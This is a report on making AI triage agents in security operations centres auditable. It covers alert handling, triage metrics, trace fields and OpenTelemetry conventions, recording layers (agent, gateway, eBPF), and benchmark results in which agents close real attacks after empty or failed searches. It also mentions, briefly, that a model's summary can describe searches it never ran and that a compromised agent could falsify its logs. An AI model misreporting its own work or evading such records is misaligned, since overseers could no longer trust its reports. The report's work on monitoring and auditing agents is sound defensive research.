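# AI observability in security operations centres: making AI decisions inspectable and auditable

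## AI agents in a security operations centre, and what it means to observe them

A security operations centre (SOC) consists of the people and systems that monitor an organisation's computers for attacks and respond to them. Many organisations run their own, while others buy part of the service from an outside firm, often to cover the night. SOCs have recently begun to give some of this work to AI agents, which are programs built on a large language model that investigate a warning on their own and decide whether a person needs to look at it. If an agent decides that nobody does, the warning may never be examined again. Anyone who later wants to check that decision depends on what the agent and the systems around it recorded at the time.

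### How an alert travels through a SOC

A SOC works from telemetry, the logs and measurements that laptops, servers, networks, cloud services and sign-in systems produce. Much of it goes into a security information and event management system (SIEM), which stores it, lets analysts search it and runs detection rules over it. Each rule describes a suspicious pattern, and the SIEM raises an alert when that pattern appears. Other tools raise alerts too. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), which reports on the yearly survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found that alerts from software on laptops and servers trigger a response in 86% of SOCs, automated SIEM alerts in 78% and reports from users in 77%.

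First-tier analysts then triage each alert, either closing it as benign, usually with no further review, or escalating it to more experienced analysts in the second and third tiers. Those analysts investigate which accounts and machines an attacker has reached, then contain the damage, for instance by disabling an account.

In a hypothetical case, a rule fires because someone has signed in to a finance employee's account in an unfamiliar way. The employee may be travelling or have bought a new phone, or a thief may have the password. The alert looks the same in each case, and only the surrounding telemetry can distinguish them.

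Most alerts turn out to be harmless, like the new phone. Rule writers aim for broad coverage because a narrow rule misses variants of an attack, but broad rules also match ordinary work. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) calls these matches "benign triggers". The rule has correctly found its pattern, but the activity is legitimate in that environment, and an analyst can know this only after checking the local context. According to the paper, analysts at large operations process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises.

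Escalating a benign alert wastes an analyst's time, but closing the alert for a real attack stops the SOC's investigation while the attacker carries on. Analysts have so little time, though, that many needless escalations also do harm. *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (IT-Online, 2026) reports on a survey of 250 professionals commissioned by Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs. The average investigation takes about 75 minutes, and 74% of organisations receive more than 50 alerts a day. Fifty investigations of that length would fill the shifts of about eight analysts. Respondents said they leave 28% of alerts uninvestigated, and 60% said that such an alert had later become a material incident. These are a vendor's figures, and another vendor, Dropzone AI, puts the uninvestigated share at 55% in ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*. It seems safe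 to believe that there is a backlog, though its size is uncertain.

### Playbooks, assistants and agents

SOCs automated parts of this work long before language models. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platforms run playbooks, which are fixed sequences of steps. For the finance sign-in, a playbook might look up the network address in a list of known bad ones, open a ticket, and disable the account if the address is on the list. It takes the same branches every time. SOAR platforms still need a lot of customisation and manual effort because incidents vary so much, as Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, point out. But when a playbook goes wrong, the fault is usually easy to find. A Splunk executive, writing in TechRadar's *Trust and judgement*, lists the usual suspects: a rule that misfired, a bad configuration, a missing data source.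 (Splunk sells both SIEM and SOAR products.)

An assistant is a language model inside a tool that the analyst already uses. It summarises alerts, drafts searches and answers questions. The analyst decides what to ask and what to do with the answer, so the assistant works only as fast as the analyst does.

An agent chooses its own searches. The language model reads the alert and writes a request, such as a SIEM search for every sign-in by this user in the past week. Software outside the model runs the request and returns the result. The model reads the result, then either writes another request or stops and gives a verdict of malicious, benign or undecided. Each request to another system is a tool call. Some tool calls only read data, such as searches, while others change something, such as disabling an account. In the invented case, the agent makes four searches. Two return records, one runs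 correctly but returns nothing, and one fails. The agent then proposes to close the alert as benign, with a confidence of 0.92.

Real products mix the three. Tim Leehealey of Strike48, a vendor of agents for SOCs, argues that the teams who get furthest break the work into narrow jobs and fixed workflow steps, and use the model only within them. Letting an agent choose its searches still changes what a later check requires. A reviewer can read a playbook to see what it did, but an agent has no such script. Running the agent again may not help, because the same input can produce a different response, so the reviewer needs a record of the original run. Jajodia and colleagues set their models to be as repeatable as possible and still saw them use different commands on similar questions, where a single wrong command could alter the final result.

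### How many SOCs use agents in 2026

Crowley reports that 79% of the 444 respondents use AI or machine learning, 36% as part of a defined workflow and 43% without one. The most common approach, at 38%, is to use a vendor's product without customising it. These figures cover every kind of AI tool, including chat windows, so they are weak evidence about agents.

Estimates of adoption for agents alone vary widely. According to Dropzone AI, which sells SOC agents, the research firm Gartner puts their market penetration at 1% to 5%, compared with 20% to 50% for assistants. Infosecurity Magazine's *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* reports a survey by Flashpoint, a threat-intelligence vendor, in which a quarter of security teams were using agentic AI in active defence and another 20% were running closed pilots. At the top end, 74% of 534 security leaders told Strike48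 that they had deployed agents in their SOC, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows*, which also gives a figure of 36% for May. The difference probably doesn't reflect a doubling within months, because the May survey, described in Strike48's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), had only 100 respondents and its 36% counted organisations with agents in production for a single use case.

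Part of the spread must come from the word "agent", which survey respondents can apply to almost any product with a language model in it. Most likely, a minority of SOCs let agents investigate live alerts, many more are testing them, and nobody has a reliable count. Use also does not imply satisfaction. The Hacker News (2026) reports on a survey by SOC-CMM, a project that publishes a maturity model for SOCs. The survey found that the use of agents rose 118% in a year, but only about 10% of respondents said AI of any kind had brought excellent value, and 71% put its value at "some" or none.

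Most teams that use agents limit the agents' autonomy. In Strike48's later survey, 47% had people carry out or pre-approve the agents' actions, 23% let agents act within set boundaries, and 30% allowed high or full autonomy.

### Measuring triage

A SOC that wants to know whether its agent triages well needs more than the share of correct verdicts. Counting attacks as the positive class, each decision falls into one of four groups: attacks escalated (true positives, TP), benign alerts escalated (false positives, FP), benign alerts closed (true negatives, TN) and attacks closed (false negatives, FN). Tsegai and colleagues score agents with these measures, among others:

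- **Precision**, TP / (TP + FP): the share of escalated alerts that are attacks.
- **Recall**, TP / (TP + FN): the share of attacks that reach an analyst.
- **False-negative rate**, FN / (TP + FN): the share of attacks that the agent closes, which is 1 minus recall.
- **Negative predictive value**, TN / (TN + FN): the share of closed alerts that really were benign.
- **Investigation load**, (TP + FP) / all alerts: the share of alerts sent to analysts.

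Suppose that 1,000 alerts arrive and 10 of them are attacks. The numbers below are invented.

| | Close everything | A selective agent | Escalate everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks escalated (TP) | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Benign alerts escalated (FP) | 0 | 52 | 990 |
| Attacks closed (FN) | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Benign alerts closed (TN) | 990 | 938 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 94.6% | 1% |
| Precision | undefined | 13.3% | 1% |
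| Recall | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| False-negative rate | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Negative predictive value | 99% | 99.8% | undefined |
| Investigation load | 0% | 6% | 100% |

A program that closes every alert without reading it is right 99% of the time but catches no attacks. Its accuracy is higher than that of the selective agent, which finds eight of the ten attacks and spares the analysts 94% of the queue. Negative predictive value, the share of closed alerts that are benign, is nearly the same for both because attacks are so rare. The false-negative rate and the analysts' load together distinguish the two.

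A SOC cannot measure the false-negative rate from its routine work, because nobody looks at the alerts the agent closes. Analysts look at every escalated alert, so precision and load take little extra work to measure. A reviewer who opened the selective agent's 940 closed alerts in random order would have to open about 314 on average to find the first of the two missed attacks.

Published test results also need careful reading. Jajodia and colleagues built SIABench, a benchmark of security investigations, and had four models judge 135 alerts as real or false. On the first 100 alerts, half of them attacks, GPT-5 was right on 98%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 96% and the small GPT-4o-mini on 75%. On the other 35, which included only five attacks, GPT-5 scored 97.1%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 88.6%, DeepSeek-Reasoner 85.7% and GPT-4o-mini 51.4%. All four models caught four of the five attacks, so their scores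 differed only in how many false alarms they recognised. Labelling all 35 alerts false would have scored 85.7%, the same as DeepSeek-Reasoner, while missing all five attacks.

Five attacks are too few to estimate a miss rate from. The test was also easier than SOC work, because each alert came with the network traffic recording needed to judge it. The results therefore suggest only that the best models of 2025 could classify an alert well when they were given the evidence. Models did worse on longer investigations. The best one answered about 82% of the questions in an average scenario but fully solved only 8 of the 25 scenarios. In tests by Tsegai and colleagues, agents that used an older model and had to find their own evidence in a SIEM missed far more attacks.

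### What observability means

Rates summarise a batch of alerts, but they don't show why the agent closed the finance alert or whether it should have. That takes observability, the ability to work out from recorded outputs what a system did and why. The term comes from control theory, where a system is observable if its internal state can be inferred from its outputs. In *What is AI observability?*, written for IBM, which sells observability software, Robertson and Kosinski (2025) define AI observability as understanding AI systems by monitoring their telemetry. The core data they list are token usage (the amount of text a model processes), response quality and model drift, which suit someone who runs an AI service and pays for it. Two of the agent logs they describe matter more to a SOC. One records tool calls, with the commands sent and the results returned, and the other records how the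 agent reached a decision. They add "when available" to the second, an important qualification because the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that produced its verdict.

Monitoring, explainability research and auditing are easy to confuse with observability. Monitoring tracks quantities chosen in advance and warns when one leaves its normal range. It might show that SIEM searches are failing more often this week, but not that a failed search led to the proposal to close the finance alert. Explainability research tries to establish why a model produces a given output from a given input, often by studying its internals. A SOC that rents its model from a company such as OpenAI or Google cannot study those internals, because the provider runs the model privately, and Robertson and Kosinski advise concentrating on what can be measured. An audit formally checks past decisions against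 a rule or standard. It relies on the record, so it cannot recover a step that nobody recorded.

The analyst who must accept or reject the agent's proposal has the most urgent need for the record. For the finance sign-in, she has a few minutes to decide, and she needs to see what the two successful searches found and that a third failed. If the screen shows only "benign, 0.92", she has no evidence to assess, and people already tend to accept a machine's suggestions.

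An engineer looking for faults compares many investigations to find out why searches failed, perhaps because a password expired or the SIEM rejected a query. The test system of Tsegai and colleagues keeps the server's error message for a rejected query and records a search that ran but matched nothing as an empty result. If a log doesn't record this difference, both look like "nothing found", and the engineer may never learn that the agent has been closing alerts because of failed searches.

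The auditor arrives months later, perhaps because a thief had taken over the finance account after all. She asks what evidence the agent had, which version of the model and its instructions was running, and whether a person approved the closure. The underlying logs may be gone by then. In Strike48's May survey, 80% of leaders called the cost of keeping log data live and searchable painful or a budget concern. Many organisations have also not decided what an auditor should ask for. SANS Institute's *AI use in cybersecurity jumped from 50% to 78% in a year* reports that more than half of the practitioners in a second SANS survey said no formal audit framework backs their governance of AI. Even so, 53% of leaders in Strike48's later survey listed a full audit trail, covering every action and the data behind it, among their conditions for trusting an agent to act alone. Only proven accuracy in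 their own environment ranked higher, at 57%.

Between them, these readers need to see five things. The first is the evidence, which includes the four search queries and their results, even the empty result and the failure. The second is the reasoning that led from that evidence to "benign". The third is how often verdicts given with 0.92 confidence are right. The fourth is the agent's actions, especially any that alter an account or a machine. The fifth is change over time, because the agent that closes a sign-in alert in March may run on a different model, or face different attacks, by September.

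## What to record about each investigation

An investigation record should let someone who wasn't there follow the agent from the alert to the verdict. The finance sign-in, with some more invented detail, can serve as an example.

### The record for the finance sign-in

The rule fires at 08:52 on 3 March, when someone signs in to the employee's account from a phone and a network the account has not used before. The agent first searches the SIEM for the account's sign-ins over the past 30 days and gets 41 records, three of them from the same city as the new sign-in. It then searches for devices registered to the account in the past week and finds one, a phone added the previous evening. Third, it searches for new mail-forwarding rules, which thieves often create to copy a victim's messages, and finds none. Its fourth search, for how the person who registered the phone proved their identity,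 fails because the agent's credential for that log has expired. The agent concludes that the employee has a new phone and proposes to close the alert.

The conclusion may well be right, but a thief with the password could also have registered a phone the evening before. The search most likely to distinguish the two cases failed, and a reviewer can notice this only if the record contains the searches themselves.

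| Field | Content for the sign-in | Question it answers | Lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert and rule | Alert ID, original event, rule version 7 | Why did the agent investigate? | Whether the rule has changed since |
| Versions | Agent 2.3, instructions 14, search tool 5, exact model | What made the decision? | Any link between an error and an update |
| Search 1 | Account's sign-ins, 1 February 08:52 to 3 March 08:52: 41 records | What was normal for this account? | The basis for "familiar city" |
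| Search 2 | Devices registered, 24 February to 3 March: 1 record | Is the phone known? | The main evidence for "benign" |
| Search 3 | New forwarding rules, 3 March 08:52 to 08:58: 0 records | Did a thief tamper with the mail? | How little time the search covered |
| Search 4 | Identity check for the new phone, 2 March: failed, credential expired | Who registered the phone? | The gap in the evidence |
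| Verdict | Benign, new phone; cites searches 1 and 2 | What did the agent claim to rely on? | Which results a reviewer should check first |
| Confidence | 0.92, written by the model | How sure did it claim to be? | Any later comparison of scores with outcomes |
| Actions | Proposed closure; changed nothing | What did the agent do, and with whose authority? | The difference between a proposal and an act |
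| Human decision | Open; will hold name, time, decision and reason | Did anyone check? | Who accepted the verdict, and why |

Some of these entries need more precision than logs usually provide. The record should give the period searched as fixed start and end times, because "the past 30 days" means a different period every day. It should also give the time the search ran, because logs can arrive late and a search at 08:58 may miss an event from 08:55. The results should include the rows themselves, since the SIEM may have deleted them by the time an auditor asks. If the agent's software shortened a long result before passing it to the model, the record should keep the shortened version too, because the model based its verdict on that version.

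Microsoft's *Observability for Generative AI and agentic AI systems* recommends a similar list for AI systems in general: the identity behind a request, the run's identifier, inputs and outputs, where retrieved data came from, and each tool call with its arguments and permissions. Its test is whether someone could reconstruct an incident from the logs. A SOC also has to record the alert, the rule version and the analyst's decision.

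### Traces and spans

Engineers usually store the steps of an investigation as a trace, which is a set of linked spans. Each span records one step, with its start time, end time, status and a list of named attributes. It also records its own ID, the trace's ID and the ID of its parent, the span that contains it. Software can use these IDs to rebuild the investigation as a tree, even if the steps ran on different machines.

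Tools need common names for the attributes, or a search written for one agent will find nothing in another agent's traces. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry, publishes such names as "semantic conventions". OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers `invoke_agent`, the span for one whole run of an agent. The steps inside a run come under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*: `chat` for a call to the model, `execute_tool` for a tool call, and `retrieval` for fetching material from a search system or a document store. The sign-in investigation has ten spans:

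```
invoke_agent signin-triage
├── chat                        requests search 1
├── execute_tool siem_search    41 records
├── chat                        requests search 2
├── execute_tool siem_search    1 record
├── chat                        requests search 3
├── execute_tool siem_search    0 records
├── chat                        requests search 4
├── execute_tool siem_search    error
└── chat                        benign, 0.92
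```

The nine inner spans all have `invoke_agent` as their parent. If the search tool called another service, that call would appear as a child of the tool's `execute_tool` span. If the agent began by fetching the SOC's notes on similar alerts, the trace would also include a `retrieval` span.

The `invoke_agent` span can hold the agent's name, identifier and version. If the SOC raises the version whenever it edits the instructions or a tool, the version also identifies which instructions and tools the agent used. An `execute_tool` span has the tool's name and an identifier for the call, a `retrieval` span has the data source, and any span that ended in an error has an `error.type`. A `chat` span includes the provider, the number of input and output tokens, and the reason the model stopped writing. If it stopped because it reached its length limit, the verdict may be incomplete.

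`chat` spans also list two model names, the one the agent requested and the one that replied. *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, an explainer from Greptime, which sells an observability database, gives the example of a request for `gpt-4o` answered by `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. An auditor needs the second name because a provider can switch the first name to a newer model.

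None of these attributes holds an alert, a rule version, a verdict with its citations or an analyst's decision. The conventions define an event for evaluation scores, but it is meant for grading an output afterwards, not for recording the agent's own 0.92. A SOC therefore has to add its own attributes or keep those fields in its ticketing system with the trace identifier.

### The conventions are still changing

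In April 2026 both OpenTelemetry documents had the status "Development", so names and structures may still change. Business Tech Navigator reported on 22 June that the project had released a stable specification, but this appears to be wrong. The conventions did move to their own repository in June, and the old page now contains only a short notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the AI gateway vendor TrueFoundry, that as of 21 August the new repository still gave their status as Development and had no official release.

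Changes to attribute names cause problems for a SOC that keeps records for years. Version 1.37 of the conventions replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search for the old name finds nothing in newer traces. Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, warns that such mismatches produce zeros on a dashboard and no error message. If the SOC stores the version of the conventions with each record, it can translate between the old and new names later.

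Groves, an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, also ranked the libraries that claim to produce these traces. He found that many depart from the conventions, some by renaming attributes. Spring AI writes every value as text, including token counts. OpenLIT, which he otherwise rates highly, attaches tool calls to the parent span instead of creating child spans for them, so the four searches in the sign-in trace would not have their own start times and statuses. This is his personal ranking from May 2026 and the libraries change quickly, but his advice to inspect the raw spans before relying on them is easy to follow.

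### What a default trace leaves out

By default, these traces contain no content. OpenTelemetry makes the arguments and result of a tool call "opt-in", so they appear only if someone has enabled them. This also applies to the text of a retrieval query, the documents it returns, the model's instructions and every message to or from the model.

With the default settings, the sign-in trace would show that three calls to `siem_search` completed and a fourth ended in an error, but it would not show the queries. The search that returned 41 records would look the same as the one that returned none, apart from their timing, and nobody could tell that the search for forwarding rules had covered only six minutes. An engineer could use this trace to find out why investigations are slow, but an analyst could not use it to check the verdict. A SOC therefore learns little from a vendor's claim to "support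 OpenTelemetry" until it has seen the trace of a real investigation.

OpenTelemetry chose this default because prompts and results are often large and likely to contain sensitive data. It also allows an organisation to put the content on the spans themselves, which suits test systems, or to store it elsewhere and put only a reference on the span. For production systems with a lot of telemetry or sensitive data, it recommends separate storage, which can have its own access rules. That suits a SOC, where the engineers who maintain the agent may have no legitimate reason to read an employee's mail activity. However, the April text still listed a common format for these references as future work, so a SOC's old references may no longer work after it changes products.

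Even with full content recorded, agent spans do not expose a model's private reasoning, as Wang notes. They can hold only what the model's provider returns.

### Recording inside the agent

Software can record an investigation inside the agent's own program, at a gateway between the agent and its tools, or in the operating system underneath.

A recorder inside the agent's program can capture the most meaning. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package that wraps each of the agent's public functions in a small recorder. When the agent calls a function, the recorder logs the start with a summary of the arguments, runs the function, and then logs either "complete", with the duration and a summary of the result, or "error". The paper calls these entries the "operational" surface. A "cognitive" surface holds prompts, replies and any reasoning that the model wrote in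 a marked section, and a "contextual" surface holds calls to databases, web services and files. All the entries share a trace identifier, so a reviewer can go from the model's stated plan to the search that followed it.

The design can leave gaps in the record. It logs summaries where a reviewer may need the full query. If a tool starts a separate program, the wrapped functions may not capture what that program does. The wrapper also logs an error only if the function raises one. If the SOC's search tool caught the expired credential error itself and returned an empty list, AgentTrace would log search 4 as complete with no results, and the record would not show the failure. The package also never lets a logging fault stop the agent, which keeps the SOC running but means an investigation can finish with part of its record missing. The paper claims minimal overhead but reports no measurements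 of it or of how complete the traces are.

### Recording at the tool gateway

A gateway, a service that all of the agent's tool calls pass through, can log the exact query, the credential the agent used, the time, and the response or refusal. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between models and tools, and OpenTelemetry has conventions for MCP. According to Greptime, the agent's side produces a client span and the tool's side a server span. If the agent passes its trace identifier with the request, the server span becomes a child of the client span. If it doesn't, the two sides produce separate traces that someone has to match by hand.

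A gateway has no access to the model's prompt, reasoning or verdict. It can prove, for example, that the SIEM returned 41 records, but not that all 41 reached the model. It also misses any call that bypasses it, so its log of tool calls is complete only if the tools accept calls only through it.

### Recording in the operating system

On Linux, eBPF lets small, checked programs run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, and watch what other programs do. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two tools that use eBPF to watch agents. Both read the traffic between the agent and its model at the point where the machine encrypts or decrypts it, and both log when the agent starts programs, opens files or makes network connections. Neither tool requires changes to the agent.

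The difficulty is connecting an action to the model reply that caused it. AgentSight, the older tool, does this after the event by comparing which program started which, how close together things happened and whether the text matches. This fails if the agent schedules a job and exits, because the system's scheduler starts the job hours later without involving the agent's own programs. AgentLoupe numbers each exchange with the model and has the kernel pass that number to programs the agent starts, files it writes and programs that later open those files.

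In two staged attacks, AgentLoupe traced delayed actions back to the original exchange with the model. Two attacks are thin evidence, and Bao and colleagues say they have not measured how often the numbers spread too far or fail to spread. The slowdown looks tolerable. Across three programming tasks, each run five times, AgentLoupe added 4.5%, 7.7% and 8.0% to the average completion time, while AgentSight added 1.7% to 4.5%. None of these tests included a SOC investigation.

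This layer adds less for the sign-in agent, which only searches remote systems, than for an agent that runs scripts. The operating system can log a connection to the SIEM but not what the SIEM did with the query. A SOC that buys its agent as a hosted service can't install anything on the vendor's machines. The technique is becoming easier to adopt for SOCs that run their own agent. OpenTelemetry (2026) announced version 1.0.0 of its own eBPF recorder for general Linux applications on 30 October.

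### Why a second record is worth having

If the agent's program writes its own log, faults in the program can make the log wrong. For example, if a bug turns a refused search into an empty list, the model's evidence and the reviewer's log will both wrongly show that the search found nothing. An attacker who takes control of the program can also falsify the log. The model's written summary is even less reliable, because it can describe searches that the model never ran.

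A gateway log, or the SIEM's own log of the queries it received, comes from different software from the trace. For the sign-in, the reviewer can match the four `execute_tool` spans against the gateway's entries. A gateway entry without a matching span means the agent did something its trace omits, while a span without a gateway entry points to a search that never left the agent or took another route. If the span for search 4 is marked "complete" but the gateway logged a refusal, the reviewer has found the fault. The comparison also helps when a trace is empty because, as OpenTelemetry pointed out in November, an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting.

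A sensible minimum for a SOC is to record the full content inside the agent and keep an independent log of tool calls. Operating system records matter mainly for agents that can run code. The independent log can also be wrong, and an administrator who can edit both logs can make them agree, so audits also need protection against tampering.

### Volume, sampling and sensitive content

Content takes up space partly because of how agents work. Each call to the model usually contains the whole conversation so far, so the first search result appears again in every later call. If the instructions take *p* tokens and each of *n* results takes *r* tokens, the agent makes *n* + 1 calls with a total input of about

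(*n* + 1)*p* + *r* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens, ignoring what the model itself writes. Take 3,000 tokens of instructions and 2,000 per result. Four searches then give 35,000 tokens, or about 140 kilobytes at four bytes per token. Twenty searches give 483,000 tokens, nearly 2 megabytes. For 10,000 alerts a day, that is 1.4 or 19 gigabytes of text. Storing each message once and referring to it afterwards reduces the longer investigation to 43,000 tokens, a saving of about 90%. The remaining volume is probably small next to the telemetry that a SOC of that size already keeps.

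Operators of busy web services often save space by keeping only a sample of their traces, but this works poorly for triage. In the earlier example of 1,000 alerts, the agent wrongly closed two attacks. If the SOC keeps a random tenth of its traces, there is an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) that it has neither of them when someone discovers the attacks. Choosing which traces to keep at the start of a run is no better, because the outcome isn't known yet. The attributes that OpenTelemetry specifies for that choice include the operation, provider and model. Waiting until the run has finished allows a rule such as "keep every error and every escalation", but a missed attack looks like an ordinary benign closure until the damage appears. A SOC should therefore keep the full record of every alert its agent closes, and sample only the telemetry it uses to monitor speed and cost.

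OpenTelemetry lets a SOC attach a function that uploads the content of each model call, whether or not the sampler keeps the span. If the sampler discards the span, the reference to the content is lost with it. The upload therefore also needs the alert's identifier so that the SOC can still find the content.

Full records also capture sensitive data. Search results contain names, locations and mail subjects, and sometimes a password that someone typed into a command. Recording tools can add other secrets. For example, AgentTrace logs the headers of web requests, which often contain access keys. The record should identify the credential that the agent used but never include the key itself. Personal data is harder to handle because the reviewer needs some of it. Replacing each user name with a consistent substitute lets the reviewer see that two records concern the same person, which asterisks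 would hide. Microsoft advises organisations to decide in advance what to capture and keep, weighing the needs of an investigation against privacy and the law.

### Why a replay may give a different verdict

Running the agent again may not reproduce the original investigation, so it can't replace a full record. The second run may search different data because late logs have arrived or old ones have expired. The provider may also have changed the model. Even with the same model and data, the response can vary. Some providers accept a seed, a number meant to fix the random choices a model makes as it writes, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result. Small differences can then grow, because a slightly different first search returns different records, which lead the agent to run a different second search.

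A complete record allows a more controlled test. An engineer can give the model the original instructions and the four stored results, and ask only for the verdict. If twenty repetitions gave "benign" twelve times and "undecided" eight times, that would suggest the evidence barely supported closing the alert. She could also replace the failed search with the answer it should have returned and see whether the verdict changes. These tests are useful, but they are new experiments on the agent and can't establish what it did on 3 March.

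## Which evidence the agent had, and which was missing

An agent can base its verdict on a log only if the SOC collects that log, the SIEM holds the relevant records when the agent searches, and the agent chooses a search that returns them. If any of these conditions fails, the agent can investigate a real break-in and find nothing suspicious, and its summary will look like one for an innocent sign-in. The investigation record therefore has to show which evidence the agent was missing.

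### Evidence available, retrieved and cited

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured these losses separately in *APTInvestBench*. They reconstructed 56 long, targeted intrusions from published reports and generated 16.4 million log records, nearly all ordinary activity. For each attacker step, they defined which combinations of records would prove it. About 70% of the steps need at least two records. For example, one record may show that a numbered process created a file, while only another shows which program had that number. Agents started from three leads, one from the attack, and wrote a report that cited records for each claim.

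Wang and colleagues removed some of the logs to imitate different SOCs. The full set of logs could prove 97.3% of the steps. Logs from laptops and servers alone could prove 85.3%, and network logs alone could prove 37.3%. When the researchers deleted older records, as a SIEM does to save space, the remaining logs could prove 65.3%.

The agents retrieved far less evidence than the logs contained. On average, eleven models retrieved enough records to prove 44.3% of the provable steps, but cited enough in their reports to prove only 25.0%. With all the logs available, GPT-6 Astra retrieved proof of 80.3%, so newer models seem to miss less of the evidence, though they still miss some. The logs were synthetic and these comparisons used only ten of the intrusions, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

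Missing data can't be the only reason agents fail, because the 44.3% counts only steps that the available logs could prove. A manager at ExtraHop, which sells network monitoring, blames missing data in TechRadar's *The visibility gap holding back the agentic SOC*. But if an agent searches badly, a SOC that buys more logs will pay for storage and still miss attacks.

### Five reasons for finding nothing

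Suppose that the agent's summary of the finance sign-in includes the line "no suspicious forwarding rules found". At least five situations could produce it.

| Situation | In the sign-in case | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing happened | Nobody created a forwarding rule | A wide search of a complete, current log is still empty |
| The search was too narrow | A thief created the rule on 2 March, but the search covered six minutes on 3 March | The query's time limits and filters |
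| The SOC does not collect the source | Nobody sends mailbox changes to the SIEM | A list of the sources the SIEM receives |
| The source is late or silent | The newest mail record is older than the sign-in | The time of the source's newest record |
| The query failed | The agent's credential had expired | The error message |

Only the first supports closing the alert, and a reviewer can accept it only after ruling out the other four.

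A search can return results and still be too narrow. In a second test by Tsegai and colleagues, an attacker was trying one web address after another on a server. The agent searched for the exact path in the alert, found only the original alert, and closed it. A search for other requests from the same sender would probably have shown the attack.

An agent that receives a list of its sources may still not use it. In one intrusion from Wang and colleagues' study, the server's records showed that the web server program had created a malicious file. An agent with access to all the logs found those records. When the same agent had only the laptop and server logs, and a list of its sources from the start, it asked for a web access log that wasn't there and never found the server records, which were still available.

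Individual records can also be missing from a source that the SOC does collect. *SherAgent* (2026), which describes a system for tracing attacks back through logs, lists bad filtering, coarse collection and tampering by attackers among the reasons. In one of its cases, a command line shows that someone unpacked an archive, but the logs contain no record of the unpacking program's activity.

A process that never runs doesn't log an error, so its failure is hard to detect. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes such a failure in a working agent system. The machine had refused to install a scheduled job, but the installer reported success. The job never ran, so there was no log to check. A SOC that looks only for error messages would similarly miss a log source that had stopped sending data.

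### Empty searches in ALERT-BENCH

Agents often close an alert after finding nothing. Tsegai and colleagues measured this with their benchmark, ALERT-BENCH. They took recorded telemetry from a network under attack and replayed it in time order into Wazuh, an open-source SIEM whose rules raised alerts. They labelled each alert by matching it to known attack events and hid the labels from the agents. Each investigation began with one alert. The agent could retrieve related alerts, search for records about a user or network address, count alerts, look for unusual patterns and look up machines. It then had to close or escalate the alert.

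The main test used 1,247 alerts from four days, 225 of them from attacks. One model, GPT-4.1, investigated every alert in five ways:

- **Direct-Prompt** makes up to three tool calls and answers in a single pass.
- **ReAct** makes up to five, reading each result before it chooses the next.
- **Self-Consistency** runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict.
- **Self-Refine** investigates, criticises its own verdict and may revise it, with up to seven calls.
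- **Chain-of-Verification** writes and answers questions to check its verdict, with up to ten calls.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so the results don't show how often the best models of 2026 miss attacks.

Every approach closed at least 40.4% of the attacks, and Chain-of-Verification closed 70.2%. Direct-Prompt, the simplest and cheapest, did best. Its published scores imply that it caught 134 attacks, missed 91 and raised 1 false alarm. Its accuracy was therefore

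(134 + 1,021) / 1,247 ≈ 92.6%.

Its precision was even higher, since 134 of its 135 escalations were attacks. A manager who saw only these two figures would think the agent worked well, but it closed two in five attacks. About one in twelve of the alerts it closed was an attack.

Most of the evidence was available. All five approaches searched the same SIEM, and 199 of the 225 attacks were caught by at least one of them, so gaps in the telemetry are unlikely to explain most of the misses. Some of those catches may be luck, since five attempts will catch more attacks than one would.

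The traces suggest that the agents missed some attacks because their searches returned no records. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned records, and 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the rates were 80.0% and 27.6%. Across all five approaches, 211 of the 602 missed attacks came from investigations that found no records.

More searching did not reliably help. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attacks when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. On the 120 attacks where both ReAct and Direct-Prompt found records, they did about equally well, with ReAct escalating 79 and Direct-Prompt 85. ReAct did worse overall largely because it ended up with no records much more often.

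Alerts that the agents closed after finding no records were about as likely to be attacks as alerts drawn at random from the sample. Of these 1,148 alerts, 937 were benign and 211 (18.4%) were attacks, while attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample. The number of benign alerts therefore does not show that closing them without records was sensible.

Closing an alert should take more evidence than escalating it, because usually nobody checks a closed alert. But the number of tool calls before the two decisions differed by at most 25%, and four of the five approaches retrieved less before closing. ReAct averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before closing and 1.24 before escalating, while Chain-of-Verification averaged 1.68 and 2.55. The fifth approach, Direct-Prompt, showed no difference.

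### How far these results reach

These findings are associations. An empty result may have led the model to close the alert, but some attacks may leave few traces and also look harmless, which would produce both the empty searches and the closures. Tsegai and colleagues use the benign alerts as a control, since finding records changed the closure rate for those alerts by at most 2.8 percentage points. This is weak evidence because the agents closed nearly all benign alerts anyway, so the rate had little room to change. A stronger test would replay the same investigation twice, once with the records and once with an empty result in their place.

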